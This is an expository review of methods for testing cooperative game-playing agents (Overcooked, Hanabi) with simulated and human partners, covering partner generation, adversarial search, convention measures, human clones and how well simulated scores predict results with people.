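None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A planner with its most capable settings passed 86% of the kitchen tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the tests that should require memory. The 75% is surprising because the planner has almost no memory. An agent can apparently pass many of the memory tests by always doing the most urgent job, without noticing that its partner has stopped working. The researchers report no scores for people, so it is unclear how far 65% falls below human play.

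A perfect score would not prove that an agent is safe to release, because the tests cover only situations that someone thought of. The tests are most useful when developers keep adding to them. After a developer fixes a failure, the test for it can detect the same failure in any later version.

### ZSC-Eval: partners that need different responses

*ZSC-Eval* needs less imagination from the tester, because it generates partners from combinations of preferences. The method resembles hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which also gives partners private rewards. A partner in ZSC-Eval tries to maximise

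$$r_w(s,a)=r(s,a)+w\cdot\phi(s,a),$$

where *r* is the game's own reward, φ records which events on a list have just occurred, and *w* gives the partner's liking or dislike for each. At most three weights differ from zero. For example, a partner might lose 20 points for picking up a dish and gain 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, so it would load pots and leave the serving to its teammate. Keeping *r* in the formula gives the partner a reason not to ruin the game.

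The program trains each partner together with a teammate rewarded only for the game score, then uses that teammate as the partner's estimated best response. The researchers generated up to 194 candidates and removed those that could not deliver a single soup even with their own teammates.

Many of the remaining candidates are redundant. Two partners may load different pots, but if both need someone to serve, they test the same skill. ZSC-Eval therefore chooses partners whose best responses differ. It counts how often each event occurs when the best response to partner i plays, records the counts as a vector θ_i, and measures the similarity of two best responses by K_ij = θ_i · θ_j. It measures the diversity of a set by the determinant of the matrix *K*.

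The determinant is 1 for two best responses with the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common. It is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, for (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0 for two identical lists. The program samples many sets of candidates and keeps the one with the largest determinant. It then adds earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners, which score about half as much with the same teammates. Each kitchen ends up with 20 or 30 partners.

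The final score, *best-response proximity*, combines the normalised scores for all partners. The researchers use the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. This makes comparisons between training methods more stable, but it is a bad choice for a release decision. Suppose an agent reaches 90% of the best possible score with 16 partners and scores zero with the other four. Its ordinary mean is 72%, but its interquartile mean is 90%. The researchers also advise reporting the range of the middle half, but that would not reveal the four failures either.

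The researchers split the test partners at the median of their self-play scores, and the normalised scores showed that the agents came closer to the best response with the weaker half. Raw scores could hide this weakness with skilled partners, because games with them tend to produce more soup anyway. Larger training populations also helped less with skilled partners, perhaps because those populations contained too few different kinds of expert.

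The choice of kitchen matters too. The training methods scored similarly in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even plain self-play did well. Adding more recipes to a kitchen made the differences between methods much larger.

Like HSP, ZSC-Eval depends on the designer's list of events. It may also favour HSP, which trains with partners made in nearly the same way. HSP ranked first in 48% of the comparisons, more than any other method. It also ranked first with human partners in Counter Circuit, so familiarity with this type of partner probably doesn't fully explain its results.

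### Searching for the styles an agent handles worst

ZSC-Eval fixes its partners before the agent plays. An *adversarial search* instead uses the agent's results to look for partners the agent cannot handle. It is hard to stop such a search from finding partners that refuse to cooperate. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), which searches only among partners that an existing model can produce. The model is the same type as GAMMA, in which 16 numbers, *z*, set the partner's style.

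1. A small network, the adversary, proposes a style *z*.
2. The partner model plays in that style, once with its own copy and once with the agent.
3. The program calculates J(π_z, π_z) − J(π_z, π_A), which estimates the agent's regret.
4. The adversary learns to propose styles with higher regret, while the agent learns to play better with them.

The partner model stays frozen, so the adversary can select among the styles the model already contains but cannot train it to sabotage the game. However, the model learned from games between programs trained by MEP, so its partners are plausible cooperative programs but may not play like people.

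Chaudhary and colleagues also tried an adversary that chose partner styles to minimize the score instead of maximizing regret. It kept choosing from one group of styles, including a partner that stood still in a corner, and the resulting agent did worse with a cloned human. The adversary that maximized regret switched styles during training, presumably as the agent learned to play with each one.

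In a study with 40 people, the GOAT agent outscored the GAMMA agent by 38% in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, the difference was not significant, possibly because both agents were close to the maximum score. Some reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹⁸¹, which is not believable for about 40 games per agent, so the significance tests probably treated repeated measurements from the same games as independent.

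Chaudhary and colleagues used the search only for training. To use it as a test, a developer would have to adapt it by stopping the agent from learning and letting only the adversary improve. The search would then produce a set of styles with which the finished agent does badly, which is more useful for finding faults than an average score.

The most important improvement is a better estimate of regret. GOAT compares the agent's score with what the partner earns alongside a copy of itself, which is often a poor teammate. Two chefs who only load pots earn nothing together. An agent that never serves also earns nothing with such a chef, so GOAT would estimate its regret as zero, even though an agent that served the soup could have scored well. The search would also pass over partners who stand still, which Knott and colleagues deliberately include in their unit tests. Wang and colleagues avoid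 this problem by measuring regret against a trained best response. That requires an extra training run for each partner, but using the highest score among several existing agents instead would take less computation.

The search must also stay close to the styles that the model learned, which GOAT enforces with a penalty and fixed limits. A tester can also check the sum of the squares of the numbers in *z*. If *z* consists of 16 independent standard normal numbers, this sum is below 26.3 in 95% of random draws, so a style far above that may be an artefact of the model. The tester should also replay every apparent failure in new games, since a search through a thousand styles will turn up some that scored badly by chance.

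Wang and colleagues train new partners to maximise the agent's regret instead of searching a frozen model. This can find styles that no existing model contains, but it needs another defence against sabotage, so they also reward each partner for playing well with its best response. Checking this only from the start of the game is not enough. For example, they describe a robot chef that cooks well until somebody comes too close, then stops for the rest of the game and blocks the kitchen. It scores well with a teammate that keeps its distance but is useless to everyone else.

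The training objective therefore rewards partners for remaining able to cooperate from the positions they reach in training, including those they reach when playing with the agent under attack. In a small game with a "sabotage" move, partners trained without this reward chose that move almost every time in over a third of the possible positions, while partners trained with it almost never did. The reward does not make the partner play like a human, but it does mean that failures count fairly against the agent, because a better agent could have succeeded with the same partner.

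### Different seeds or independent implementations

The easiest way to get unfamiliar partners is to rerun the same training program with a new seed. But a partner built by another team would also differ in many small technical choices. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether those choices matter. They used Other-Play, a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options, and Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

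Wolski and colleagues made 22 implementations by changing details such as the network design, the learning-rate schedule and how the weights were initialized. They trained eight seeds of each, 176 agents in all, and discarded the 11 implementations whose agents played poorly with their own copies. Agents from the remaining 11 scored an average of 4.89 with other seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 with agents from different implementations.

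The 95% confidence intervals are 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, so a real gap of about 0.3 points is possible, but a large one is unlikely. Wolski and colleagues conclude that different seeds are a reasonable substitute for different implementations. However, they tested only one game and one training method, and a single team made all the variations. Independent programmers might interpret the method's description differently.

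A few seeds are not enough to evaluate an implementation. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. If every seed plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one weak agent, which makes the whole implementation look bad. Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per implementation to calculate confidence intervals, so the results are independent.

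The finding is about partners who agreed in advance to use the same training method, and people have made no such agreement. For instance, high-entropy self-play agents played Hanabi well with agents trained from other random seeds but poorly with human proxies. A developer preparing an agent to play with people should spend the saved effort on different kinds of partner.

### Running and reporting the test

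A developer needs three separate groups of partners: one for training, one for choosing among versions of the agent, and one for the final test. JaxAHT tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each training method and chose the best using partners that appeared in neither training nor the final test. If it had used the test partners to choose, part of the winner's score would have come from luck with those particular partners.

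New seeds alone may not make the test partners different enough from the training partners. ZSC-Eval reports that MEP populations with different seeds, settings and network designs still learned similar behaviour. At least some test partners should therefore come from a method not used in training.

The test partners should also stay hidden until the agent is final. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) uses a protocol in which the developer has no access to the test population during training and cannot train the agent further once testing begins. A hosted test, like the one for Hanabi, can prevent access to the test partners during training. If a developer uses a failure with a test partner to improve the agent, the developer should treat that partner as a training partner and replace it in the final test.

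Evaluators should report results separately for each type of partner and give the number of partners of each type. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained by fictitious co-play did especially well with test partners trained by self-play, which resemble their training partners. In two kitchens, the CoMeDi agent matched Wang and colleagues' agent overall, but mostly because of its high scores with self-play partners, which an overall average would conceal. Evaluators should also report the lower-tail average and both raw and normalised scores.

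Confidence intervals need an explanation of what variation they cover. In JaxAHT and ROTATE, they cover differences between training runs with a fixed set of partners, which is suitable for comparing training methods. A developer releasing one particular agent needs to know how much its score would change with other partners. If the test partners are a random sample, the developer can estimate this by resampling them when calculating the interval.

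Scores also leave out behaviour that people may dislike. If two agents each deliver ten soups, but one bumps into its partner five times and the other 40 times, both would get the same score with a simulated partner, which does not get annoyed. Developers can use the game records to measure collisions per delivery, time spent blocking the partner, idle time and how the players divided the work.

Agents that score higher with people do not always get better ratings from them. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, TALENTS outscored both of its rivals when playing with people, but its ratings for trust and smooth teamwork were significantly higher than those of only one. In Chaudhary and colleagues' study, the GOAT agent scored higher than the other agents in the harder kitchen, but participants found it about as frustrating as the others.

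## What cloned partners fail to reproduce

A human proxy can match people closely on average and still differ from them in the few situations that decide whether a team succeeds. The usual checks barely detect these differences. If one Hanabi move in 250 depends on a special convention, and a clone gives the right move there a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, its average cross-entropy loss rises by less than 0.01. That increase is easy to miss next to the loss of 0.54 for the two-player proxies in the public Hanabi challenge.

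### Measuring what a hint conveys beyond its literal content

Anyone who knows the hints so far and the cards in view can calculate the probability that a play in Hanabi will fail. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare this *literal failure probability* with what actually happens. The *convention gap* is the average literal failure probability of the cards played, minus the share of those plays that failed:

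$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

where *p̂_i* is the literal failure probability of play *i*, and *y_i* is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In one example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. The player counts the copies not in view.

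| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies left | Playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight remaining copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. This assumes that the player knows nothing about the other cards in their hand. Otherwise, the calculation has to cover every possible hand. If people made 100 plays like this and only 10 failed, the gap between the literal and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points. The extra information probably came from the partner's decision to give that hint at that moment.

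Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only the record of the game. But a positive gap can arise without an agreed convention. In one simulation, a simple program that always played the card its partner had just hinted at had a gap of 15.5 points, because the partner tended to hint at playable cards. A larger gap also does not mean better play, since a program that plays only cards certain to be playable has a gap of zero.

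### People and the levels of off-belief learning

Off-belief learning trains Hanabi agents in levels, and at each level the agent interprets earlier moves as if a fixed policy had made them. For level 1, that policy picks legal moves at random, so the agent learns almost nothing from a hint beyond its literal content. For level 2, the assumed policy is the level 1 agent's, for level 3 it is the level 2 agent's, and so on. If the level 1 agent tends to hint at playable cards, for example, the level 2 agent can learn to treat a hint as a reason to play.

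Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, measure people and these agents on the same scale. The human figures come from 425 two-player games by 155 people on hanab.live, which also supplied the games for the challenge proxies. The agents played with copies of themselves.

| Player | Literal failure probability | Plays that failed | Convention gap (points) |
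|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

People have a larger gap than any of the agents because they play cards that look much riskier on the literal evidence. The larger gap doesn't reflect stronger play, since these people averaged 18.52 points a game and Level 5 averages 24.16.

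About three quarters of level 5's gap comes from the rule of playing a card as soon as the partner hints at its colour. If the hints carried only their literal meaning, 41.1% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8% of level 5's do. People follow the same rule, and their gap in this situation is 40.9 points, compared with 40.3 for level 5.

### Hinting at one card to make the partner play another

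The biggest difference is in what Fukushima and Puphal call *indirect reference*, where a hint about one card leads the partner to play a different one, as in the finesse. In a two-player game, both cards are in the partner's hand.

In the clearest cases of indirect reference, a player responds to a colour hint about one card by immediately playing a different card that no hint has pointed to. People did this 193 times. Going by the literal evidence alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 11 (5.7%) did. Indirect reference accounts for about 4% of people's plays, or a little under one per game, but only 0.5% of level 5's plays.

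Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint. At each level, the agent interprets a hint as if the previous level's agent had given it. The first of these agents moves at random, so its hints about one card never recommend another. They found the same human pattern in 1,752 of the games released for the Hanabi challenge. Those games come from the same community of trained players, so the result may not apply to casual players.

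The value of indirect reference in points is unclear. Fukushima and Puphal measured what each of level 5's conventions contributed by blocking it, but they could not do this for a convention that no level uses often enough. Blocking any one of eight major conventions lowered the score by at most 0.39 points a game, partly because the agent often played the same card a turn or two later. Blocking all eight lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the drops from blocking each one separately. A proxy that has lost one rare convention might therefore still score normally when paired with its own copy, and a developer who checks only that score would not notice the missing convention.

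The loss could matter more with an unfamiliar agent. An agent that gives hints without considering how an experienced player might read them can lead that player to play the wrong card. A proxy that has never learned the finesse would not make this mistake, so the agent would look safer than it is. This might help explain why a level-4 agent scored far better with the challenge proxies than with the strict Will-Hanabi bot, although those partners differ in other ways.

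### What a clone of human play kept and lost

Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 of the released human games and a control clone on a similar number of level 5's games. Both had the same network design and training settings. Before training either clone, they registered four predictions:

- The control clone would keep level 5's conventions.
- The human clone would keep the common response to colour hints but lose indirect reference and plays of cards without hints.
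- Clones would preserve more when they had more data.
- The human clone would play less coherently with its own copy than the control clone would.

When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game, and the control clone scored zero in 97.2% of games. These results fit the last prediction but reveal little about the clones' conventions. The researchers therefore paired each clone with level 5 for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays.

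| The card played | People (points) | Level 5 (points) | Human clone with level 5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a colour hint about it | 51–52 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| Any card, right after a colour hint about another card | 61.3 | 13.7 | −5.7 |
| Any card, right after a rank hint about another card | 41.1 | 10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 48.8 | 23.5 | −32.0 |
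| Older card, with no hint about it | 43.2 | 18.3 | −17.6 |

The human clone followed the common convention but did badly in all the rarer situations. (The last four rows overlap because most of people's plays without a hint follow a hint about another card.) When the clone played its newest card without a hint, 95.5% of the plays failed. It had learned that people sometimes make such plays, but apparently not when they make them. These figures rest on few plays. The −5.7 has a confidence interval from −21.6 to 12.9, but even the upper end is far below the human figure.

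The control clone kept its source's pattern. When it partnered with level 5, its gaps in different situations correlated at 0.93 with level 5's own. A larger control clone, trained on 20,000 games, reached 0.97 and an overall gap of 21.22 points, almost the same as level 5's. Cloning can therefore preserve conventions when they appear often enough in the records. The human clone's training data included only about 400 plays that followed a colour hint about another card, among more than 110,000 recorded moves.

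The choice of partner weakens the comparison. Level 5 rarely uses indirect reference, so even a perfect copy of a human player could mistake an ordinary hint for a finesse. Real people also make this mistake with programs. In an older set of games between people and rule-based agents, Fukushima and colleagues found that when people played cards that had received no hints, the plays failed 84.3% of the time, compared with the 72.2% expected from the literal evidence. The control clone had an easier test because its partner was the agent it had learned from.

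Fukushima and Puphal reply that the partner cannot explain everything, since the control clone had a gap of 2.6 points on newest cards without hints, with the same partner. But that clone had learned level 5's habits, including when level 5 makes such plays. A better test, which would need no partner, would show the human clone recorded positions in which a person responded to a finesse and check how likely it is to choose the same card as the person.

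The experiment also tested only plain cloning on a small dataset, not the proxies used in the public challenge, which learned from far more games and then improved through self-play. The two-player proxies had about 60 times as many games, so they may well have learned the finesse. Self-play could help them use it more reliably, but the penalty for departing from the clone cannot preserve a convention that the clone never learned. Dizdarević and colleagues could settle the question by calculating the convention gap for each situation in games between their proxies.

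### Reacting within a game and learning across games

People also change how they play as they get used to a partner, which a clone without memory cannot do. In Cramped Room, for example, Carroll and colleagues saw people learn the fixed route that self-play agents took when carrying soup and stay out of the way. An agent trained with a clone that has no memory gets no practice with a partner who learns.

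A partner with a memory can do more, but remembering the current game is different from learning over several games.

| Partner | What its next move depends on |
|---|---|
| Overcooked clone without memory | The present situation |
| Hanabi proxy | Everything it has seen and done in this game |
| Person | This game and earlier games with the same agent |

A Hanabi proxy can respond to an unexpected hint later in the same game, but it carries no memory into the next game. However many games they play together, the agent under test always starts with a partner that is unfamiliar with it.

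A clone without memory can make a rigid agent look worse than it would with a person who adapts. In an invented example, an agent always circles a kitchen clockwise, and the clone chooses either direction with equal probability on each of 20 laps, so they collide about 10 times. A person who starts out anticlockwise and changes direction after two collisions collides only twice. A developer may still care that the person had to do all the adapting.

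Memory helps a cloned partner only if the training records show people adapting to their partners, and the hanab.live games show little adaptation. Pairs with one recorded game together had a convention gap of 23.6 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more, and the confidence intervals overlap. Players already know the same conventions, so they seldom have to work out what an unfamiliar partner means.

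In older human-AI games, people played with three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, while the third just gave information. The cards people played had about the same literal failure probability with all three (38% to 41%), but 34.4% of plays failed with the third agent, compared with 14.4% and 17.6% with the others. On average, people apparently kept taking risks that the third agent's hints did not justify. A proxy trained only on games between experts has no examples of this behavior.

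An AI model can match people's results without adapting to its partner as much as people do. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, tested this with The Mind, a card game in which partners must play numbered cards in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. The researchers had 150 people and several AI models play ten rounds with simple programs whose timing rules they knew. The best models succeeded at least as often as people, and a similar strategy explained both groups' timing. However, people adjusted to their partner over the rounds more than the models did.

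Some of the programs in that study adapted their pace using a simple rule that a tester could reuse. They started by waiting half a second for each number between the last card and their own lowest card. After every play, they adjusted their pace 30% of the way towards the pace of that play. If the other player took 20 seconds to play a card 20 higher than the last, or one second per number, the program slowed from 0.5 to 0.65 seconds per number.

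In Overcooked, people can adapt to a partner without changing the team's score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that people who played repeatedly with a trained agent gradually took over more of the deliveries, while the team delivered about the same number of dishes. The agent could do most of the work alone, which probably hid any improvement in the person's play. A tester who wants to detect adaptation should also record who does which job.

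A rising score can also mean that people are learning the game rather than the partner. Liang and colleagues found that participants scored higher as they played more games. Since the agents came in random order, much of the improvement probably came from general practice. *NestRL* (2026) deals with this by giving people a practice game and two five-game rounds with rule-based partners before the main test. They then play two more five-game rounds with each agent. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent, so the researchers could see whether a team improved with familiarity.

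Language models can learn across games if the earlier games stay in their input, but they may not learn as a person would. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), partners played 50 rounds in which they took turns describing abstract figures for each other to identify. Pairs of people developed shared ways of referring to the figures, and so did pairs of GPT-5 models, but pairs of one person and one GPT-5 model did not. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants to use a language model as a partner that learns should test it with people first.

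### Whose play the records contain

A clone can only imitate the people in its training data, who are rarely a sample of the agent's future users. Overcooked studies mostly recruit crowd workers, who play briefly with a stranger for money. The people in Carroll and colleagues' user study were 20 to 59 years old, so a developer would learn little from it about children or retired people. The researchers also removed the weakest games from the clones' training data.

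The Hanabi proxies were trained on games played by enthusiasts, and the records of those games are selective. The released two-player challenge games all scored between 13 and 25, with an average of 23.4. In the 425 games that Fukushima and colleagues collected without selecting by score, people lost 87, about one in five, by making three mistakes. Proxies that almost never lose are therefore probably too reliable, although the two samples may also differ in other ways, such as the players' experience.

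Selecting high-scoring games can remove successful human habits as well as mistakes. Plays that follow a colour hint about another card make up 2.64% of plays in the broader sample but 1.08% in the challenge games. Plays of cards without a hint fall from 5.4% to 1.7%. Fukushima and Puphal consider these differences consistent with selection by score. If so, the filter removed over half of the examples that the human clone could have learned the finesse from.

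Some of the players a human clone learns from may be bots. Of the 1,055 finished games that Fukushima and colleagues downloaded from hanab.live, 457 included a known bot. They removed these games and then the plays of other suspicious accounts. Fukushima and Puphal could not check the released challenge games in the same way because those games do not include player identities, so their human clone may have imitated some bots.

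A few players can also dominate a large dataset. Two of the 228 participants in the older human-AI games made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. A clone trained on all the plays would learn mostly from two people. Limiting the number of games from each person or weighting people equally in training would reduce this problem. Both remedies require knowing which games belong to the same player, so the public Overcooked and Hanabi datasets should identify players by anonymous codes.

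## Whether results with simulated partners carry over to people

A test with simulated partners can be useful even if the partners differ from people in many ways, as long as it has *predictive validity*, meaning that its results predict results with people. The test might predict the score an agent will earn with people, how several agents will rank, or which failures people will run into. It can predict one of these well without predicting the others.

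Suppose agent A scores 150 with a simulated partner and 110 with people, while agent B scores 120 and 80. The simulated test overstates both scores by 40 points but ranks the agents correctly. If A instead scored 100 with the simulated partner and 97 with people, while B scored 98 and 101, the test would be off by only three points for each agent but would rank them incorrectly. The developer could not learn from the scores in either case whether A blocks doorways.

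A developer choosing between two versions of an agent mainly needs to know which one works better with people. To decide whether a single agent is good enough to release, the developer needs a fairly accurate estimate of its score with people and a list of its failures.

### Forecasting the score

Ahmad and colleagues give average scores on five Overcooked layouts for two agents, their own IAD and the older HiPT. They paired each agent with a cloned partner and with 24 people.

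| Layout | HiPT with the clone | HiPT with people | IAD with the clone | IAD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 80 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 136 | 124 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 46 | 97 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 40 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Average | 59 | 64 | 90 | 95 |

On individual layouts, scores with the clone differ from scores with people by an average of 25 points for HiPT and 32 for IAD. These errors almost cancel out, so the clone's averages in the last row are only five points too low for each agent. A developer who looked only at those averages would trust the clone far too much. The comparison assumes that games with the clone and with people were equally long.

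On each layout, scores with the clone are either too high for both agents or too low for both, and a tester could use this pattern. Suppose a developer had already tested HiPT with people and wanted to forecast IAD's scores with people. In Cramped Room, HiPT scored 13 points less with people than with the clone, so the developer would subtract 13 from IAD's score with the clone. Correcting all five layouts this way reduces the average error for IAD from 32 points to 9. Multiplying IAD's scores by the ratio of HiPT's score with people to its score with the clone reduces the error only to 18.

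These figures are probably too favorable, because the same 24 people played with both agents and any peculiarity of the group affects both sets of scores. Still, the method takes little effort. A developer can keep one old agent as a reference, test it with people once, and use it to correct the simulated scores of later versions.

The clone was less reliable about where the new agent would help most. With the clone, IAD's lead over HiPT ranged from 25% in Counter Circuit to 88% in Asymmetric Advantages. With people, the lead was 58% in Counter Circuit and 46% in Asymmetric Advantages, and it was largest in Forced Coordination, at 75%. (The text of the paper puts the improvement with people at 22% to 47%, but the published averages give 30% to 75%.)

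Scores can also differ because the agent changes between the two tests. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which introduced the TALENTS agent, the game ran at ten steps per second, but people typically took only three or four actions per second. The researchers slowed the agents down for the games with people, so they suspect the agents' long-term planning suffered. A drop in score could therefore come from the slowdown rather than the human partner. Running the simulated test at the reduced speed would separate these two effects.

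### How much agreement in rankings can show

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *n* is the number of agents and *d_i* is the difference between agent *i*'s position in one ranking and its position in the other. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose simulated partners rank four agents A, B, C, D, and people rank them A, C, B, D. Two agents have each moved one place, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. With only four agents, a correlation this high can arise by chance. Of the 24 possible rankings, one matches the simulated ranking exactly and three differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random ranking reaches 0.8 or more 17% of the time (4/24).

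| Agents compared | Chance of the same winner | Chance of the same order | Lowest correlation that chance reaches less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | None |
| 4 | 25% | 4% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.90 |
| 7 | 14% | 0.02% | 0.71 |

When a study compares only two or three agents, results with simulated partners and with people could easily rank them in the same order by chance. Repeating the comparison on several layouts adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same agents, and often the same people, play each one.

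Noise in the human scores lowers the correlation too. A tester can estimate how much by randomly splitting the participants in half and correlating the agents' average scores in one half with those in the other. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the whole group's averages is about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The tester should not expect even a perfect simulator to correlate with those averages much above the square root of their reliability. For an *r* of 0.6, that ceiling is about 0.87.

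Near ties cause a different problem, since a tiny difference in score can change an agent's rank. Reporting how many points the developer would lose by trusting the simulated ranking therefore helps. To calculate this loss, the developer takes the best score any agent achieves with human partners and subtracts the score that the agent ranked first in simulation achieves with them. If the two scores differ by one point, the wrong order hardly matters.

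### Studies that tested the same agents both ways

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 tested several agents with simulated partners, then tested some or all of those agents with people. In the newest, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a burrito-making version of Overcooked in which each player sees only a seven-by-seven window around their own chef. Their agent, PIP, estimates where an unseen partner is and what that partner will do next.

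| Study | Simulated partner | People | Agents tested both ways | Same winner? | Chance of this by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Clone of human play | 40 | 7 | Yes, on all five layouts | 1 in 7 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Clone of human play | 24 | 2 (of 4 in simulation) | Yes, on all five layouts | 1 in 2 |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 12 programs with different preferences | 119 | 3 | Yes, overall | 1 in 3 |
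| Yang and colleagues | 12 programs with different preferences | 66 | 3 (of 7 in simulation) | Yes, overall | 1 in 3 |

The last column treats each study as a single comparison. If simulated and human results were unrelated, they would have the same winner in all four studies about once in 126 times. Earlier work found similar agreement. For example, the agent that did best with people also did best with Carroll and colleagues' test clone.

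That is encouraging, but in all four studies the best agent was the researchers' own new one. They had reason to keep developing it until it did well in simulation, and a paper whose agent then lost with people would be harder to publish. The evidence would be stronger if a team with no agent of its own tested other teams' agents with both simulated partners and people.

The choice of agents for the human study also matters. With the clone, an agent trained by fictitious co-play came second to IAD on every layout, and HiPT came third. To keep the sessions short, Ahmad and colleagues tested only IAD and HiPT with people, so we don't know whether IAD would also have beaten the fictitious co-play agent with human partners. Yang and colleagues similarly chose three of seven agents, PIP, GAMMA and GOAT. PIP clearly led the other two in most layouts, averaging 249 points in the open kitchen compared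 with 166 for GOAT and 163 for GAMMA. But in the forced-coordination layout, PIP averaged 25.4 and an agent left out of the human study averaged 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

Even with simulated partners, whether GAMMA or GOAT did better depended on the game. GOAT did better in three of the four burrito kitchens, while GAMMA did better in an Overcooked kitchen with restricted vision (350 to 326) and in a mining game (171 to 153). A developer who wants to know how two similar agents will rank with people should at least test them in the game that people will play.

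In simulation, TALENTS was weak on one layout, Forced Coordination, where it scored 57 points compared with 79 for an agent trained directly on the partner population. The analysis of the games with people pools three layouts, so it does not show whether this weakness carried over to people.

### Agreement below first place

Tests with simulated partners and tests with people can agree on the best agent but rank the others differently. Kang and colleagues show scores with the clone and with people in charts, but they give exact figures for cross-play between random seeds and for the average number of deliveries in games with people. The table compares these exact figures for six of their seven agents. E3T is an agent trained with a partner that mixes the agent's own moves with random ones.

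| Agent | Cross-play, five layouts | Cross-play, without Asymmetric Advantages | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues' agent | 279 | 225 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 160 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 68 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 132 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 102 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 119 | 2.1 |

The same agent comes first in every column, but E3T, which is fifth in cross-play across all five layouts, is a close second with people. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is only 0.03. Leaving Asymmetric Advantages out of the cross-play average raises the correlation to 0.46, mostly because self-play agents earn about 500 points in that layout, more than in the other four combined. With six agents, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance, and deliveries are not quite the same as scores. Even so, the correlation changes enough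 that a tester should decide how to combine layouts before looking at the human results, or use a measure that gives each layout equal weight.

Rankings with people also vary between studies. MEP made more deliveries than GAMMA in this study, but GAMMA scored slightly higher than MEP in Liang and colleagues' study with 80 people. The two teams trained their own versions of the agents and used different kitchens and participants. Rankings with simulated partners can't be expected to match those with people more consistently than studies with people match each other.

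### A planned test with 100 people

Simmons and colleagues write that researchers "rarely" test directly how well cross-play rankings predict coordination with people. They have designed a study to test this with their spacecraft-landing game, and in their October 2026 paper they describe the study as approved and scheduled.

Each of 100 participants will land the craft alone 20 times, then 20 times with each of four types of agent in random order, and then alone another 20 times. A landing takes about ten seconds, so the whole session needs only 20 minutes of play. The researchers will train ten agents of each type and have ten people play with each one, which prevents a single lucky training run from deciding the result. Their statistical model splits the average score of person *i* with agent type *j* into four parts:

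$$S_{ij}=m_j+a_i+b_{jk}+e_{ij}.$$

Here *m_j* is the expected score for the agent type, *a_i* is how much better or worse than average the person is, *b_jk* is the same for the particular trained agent *k* the person played with, and *e_ij* is the remainder. Separating out the person's skill matters because players' average scores in the pilot differed by several hundred points.

In cross-play, the four types of agent averaged 251.7 (population-based training), 250.8 (the study's own method), 244.4 (fictitious co-play) and 227.7 (agents that learned together with their partners). The top three are so close that their order could easily change. If scores with people reversed the order of those three and left the fourth in last place, the rank correlation would fall to 0.2, even though cross-play had barely separated the three. For this study, a fairer test than rank correlation is whether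 the fourth type also does worse with people.

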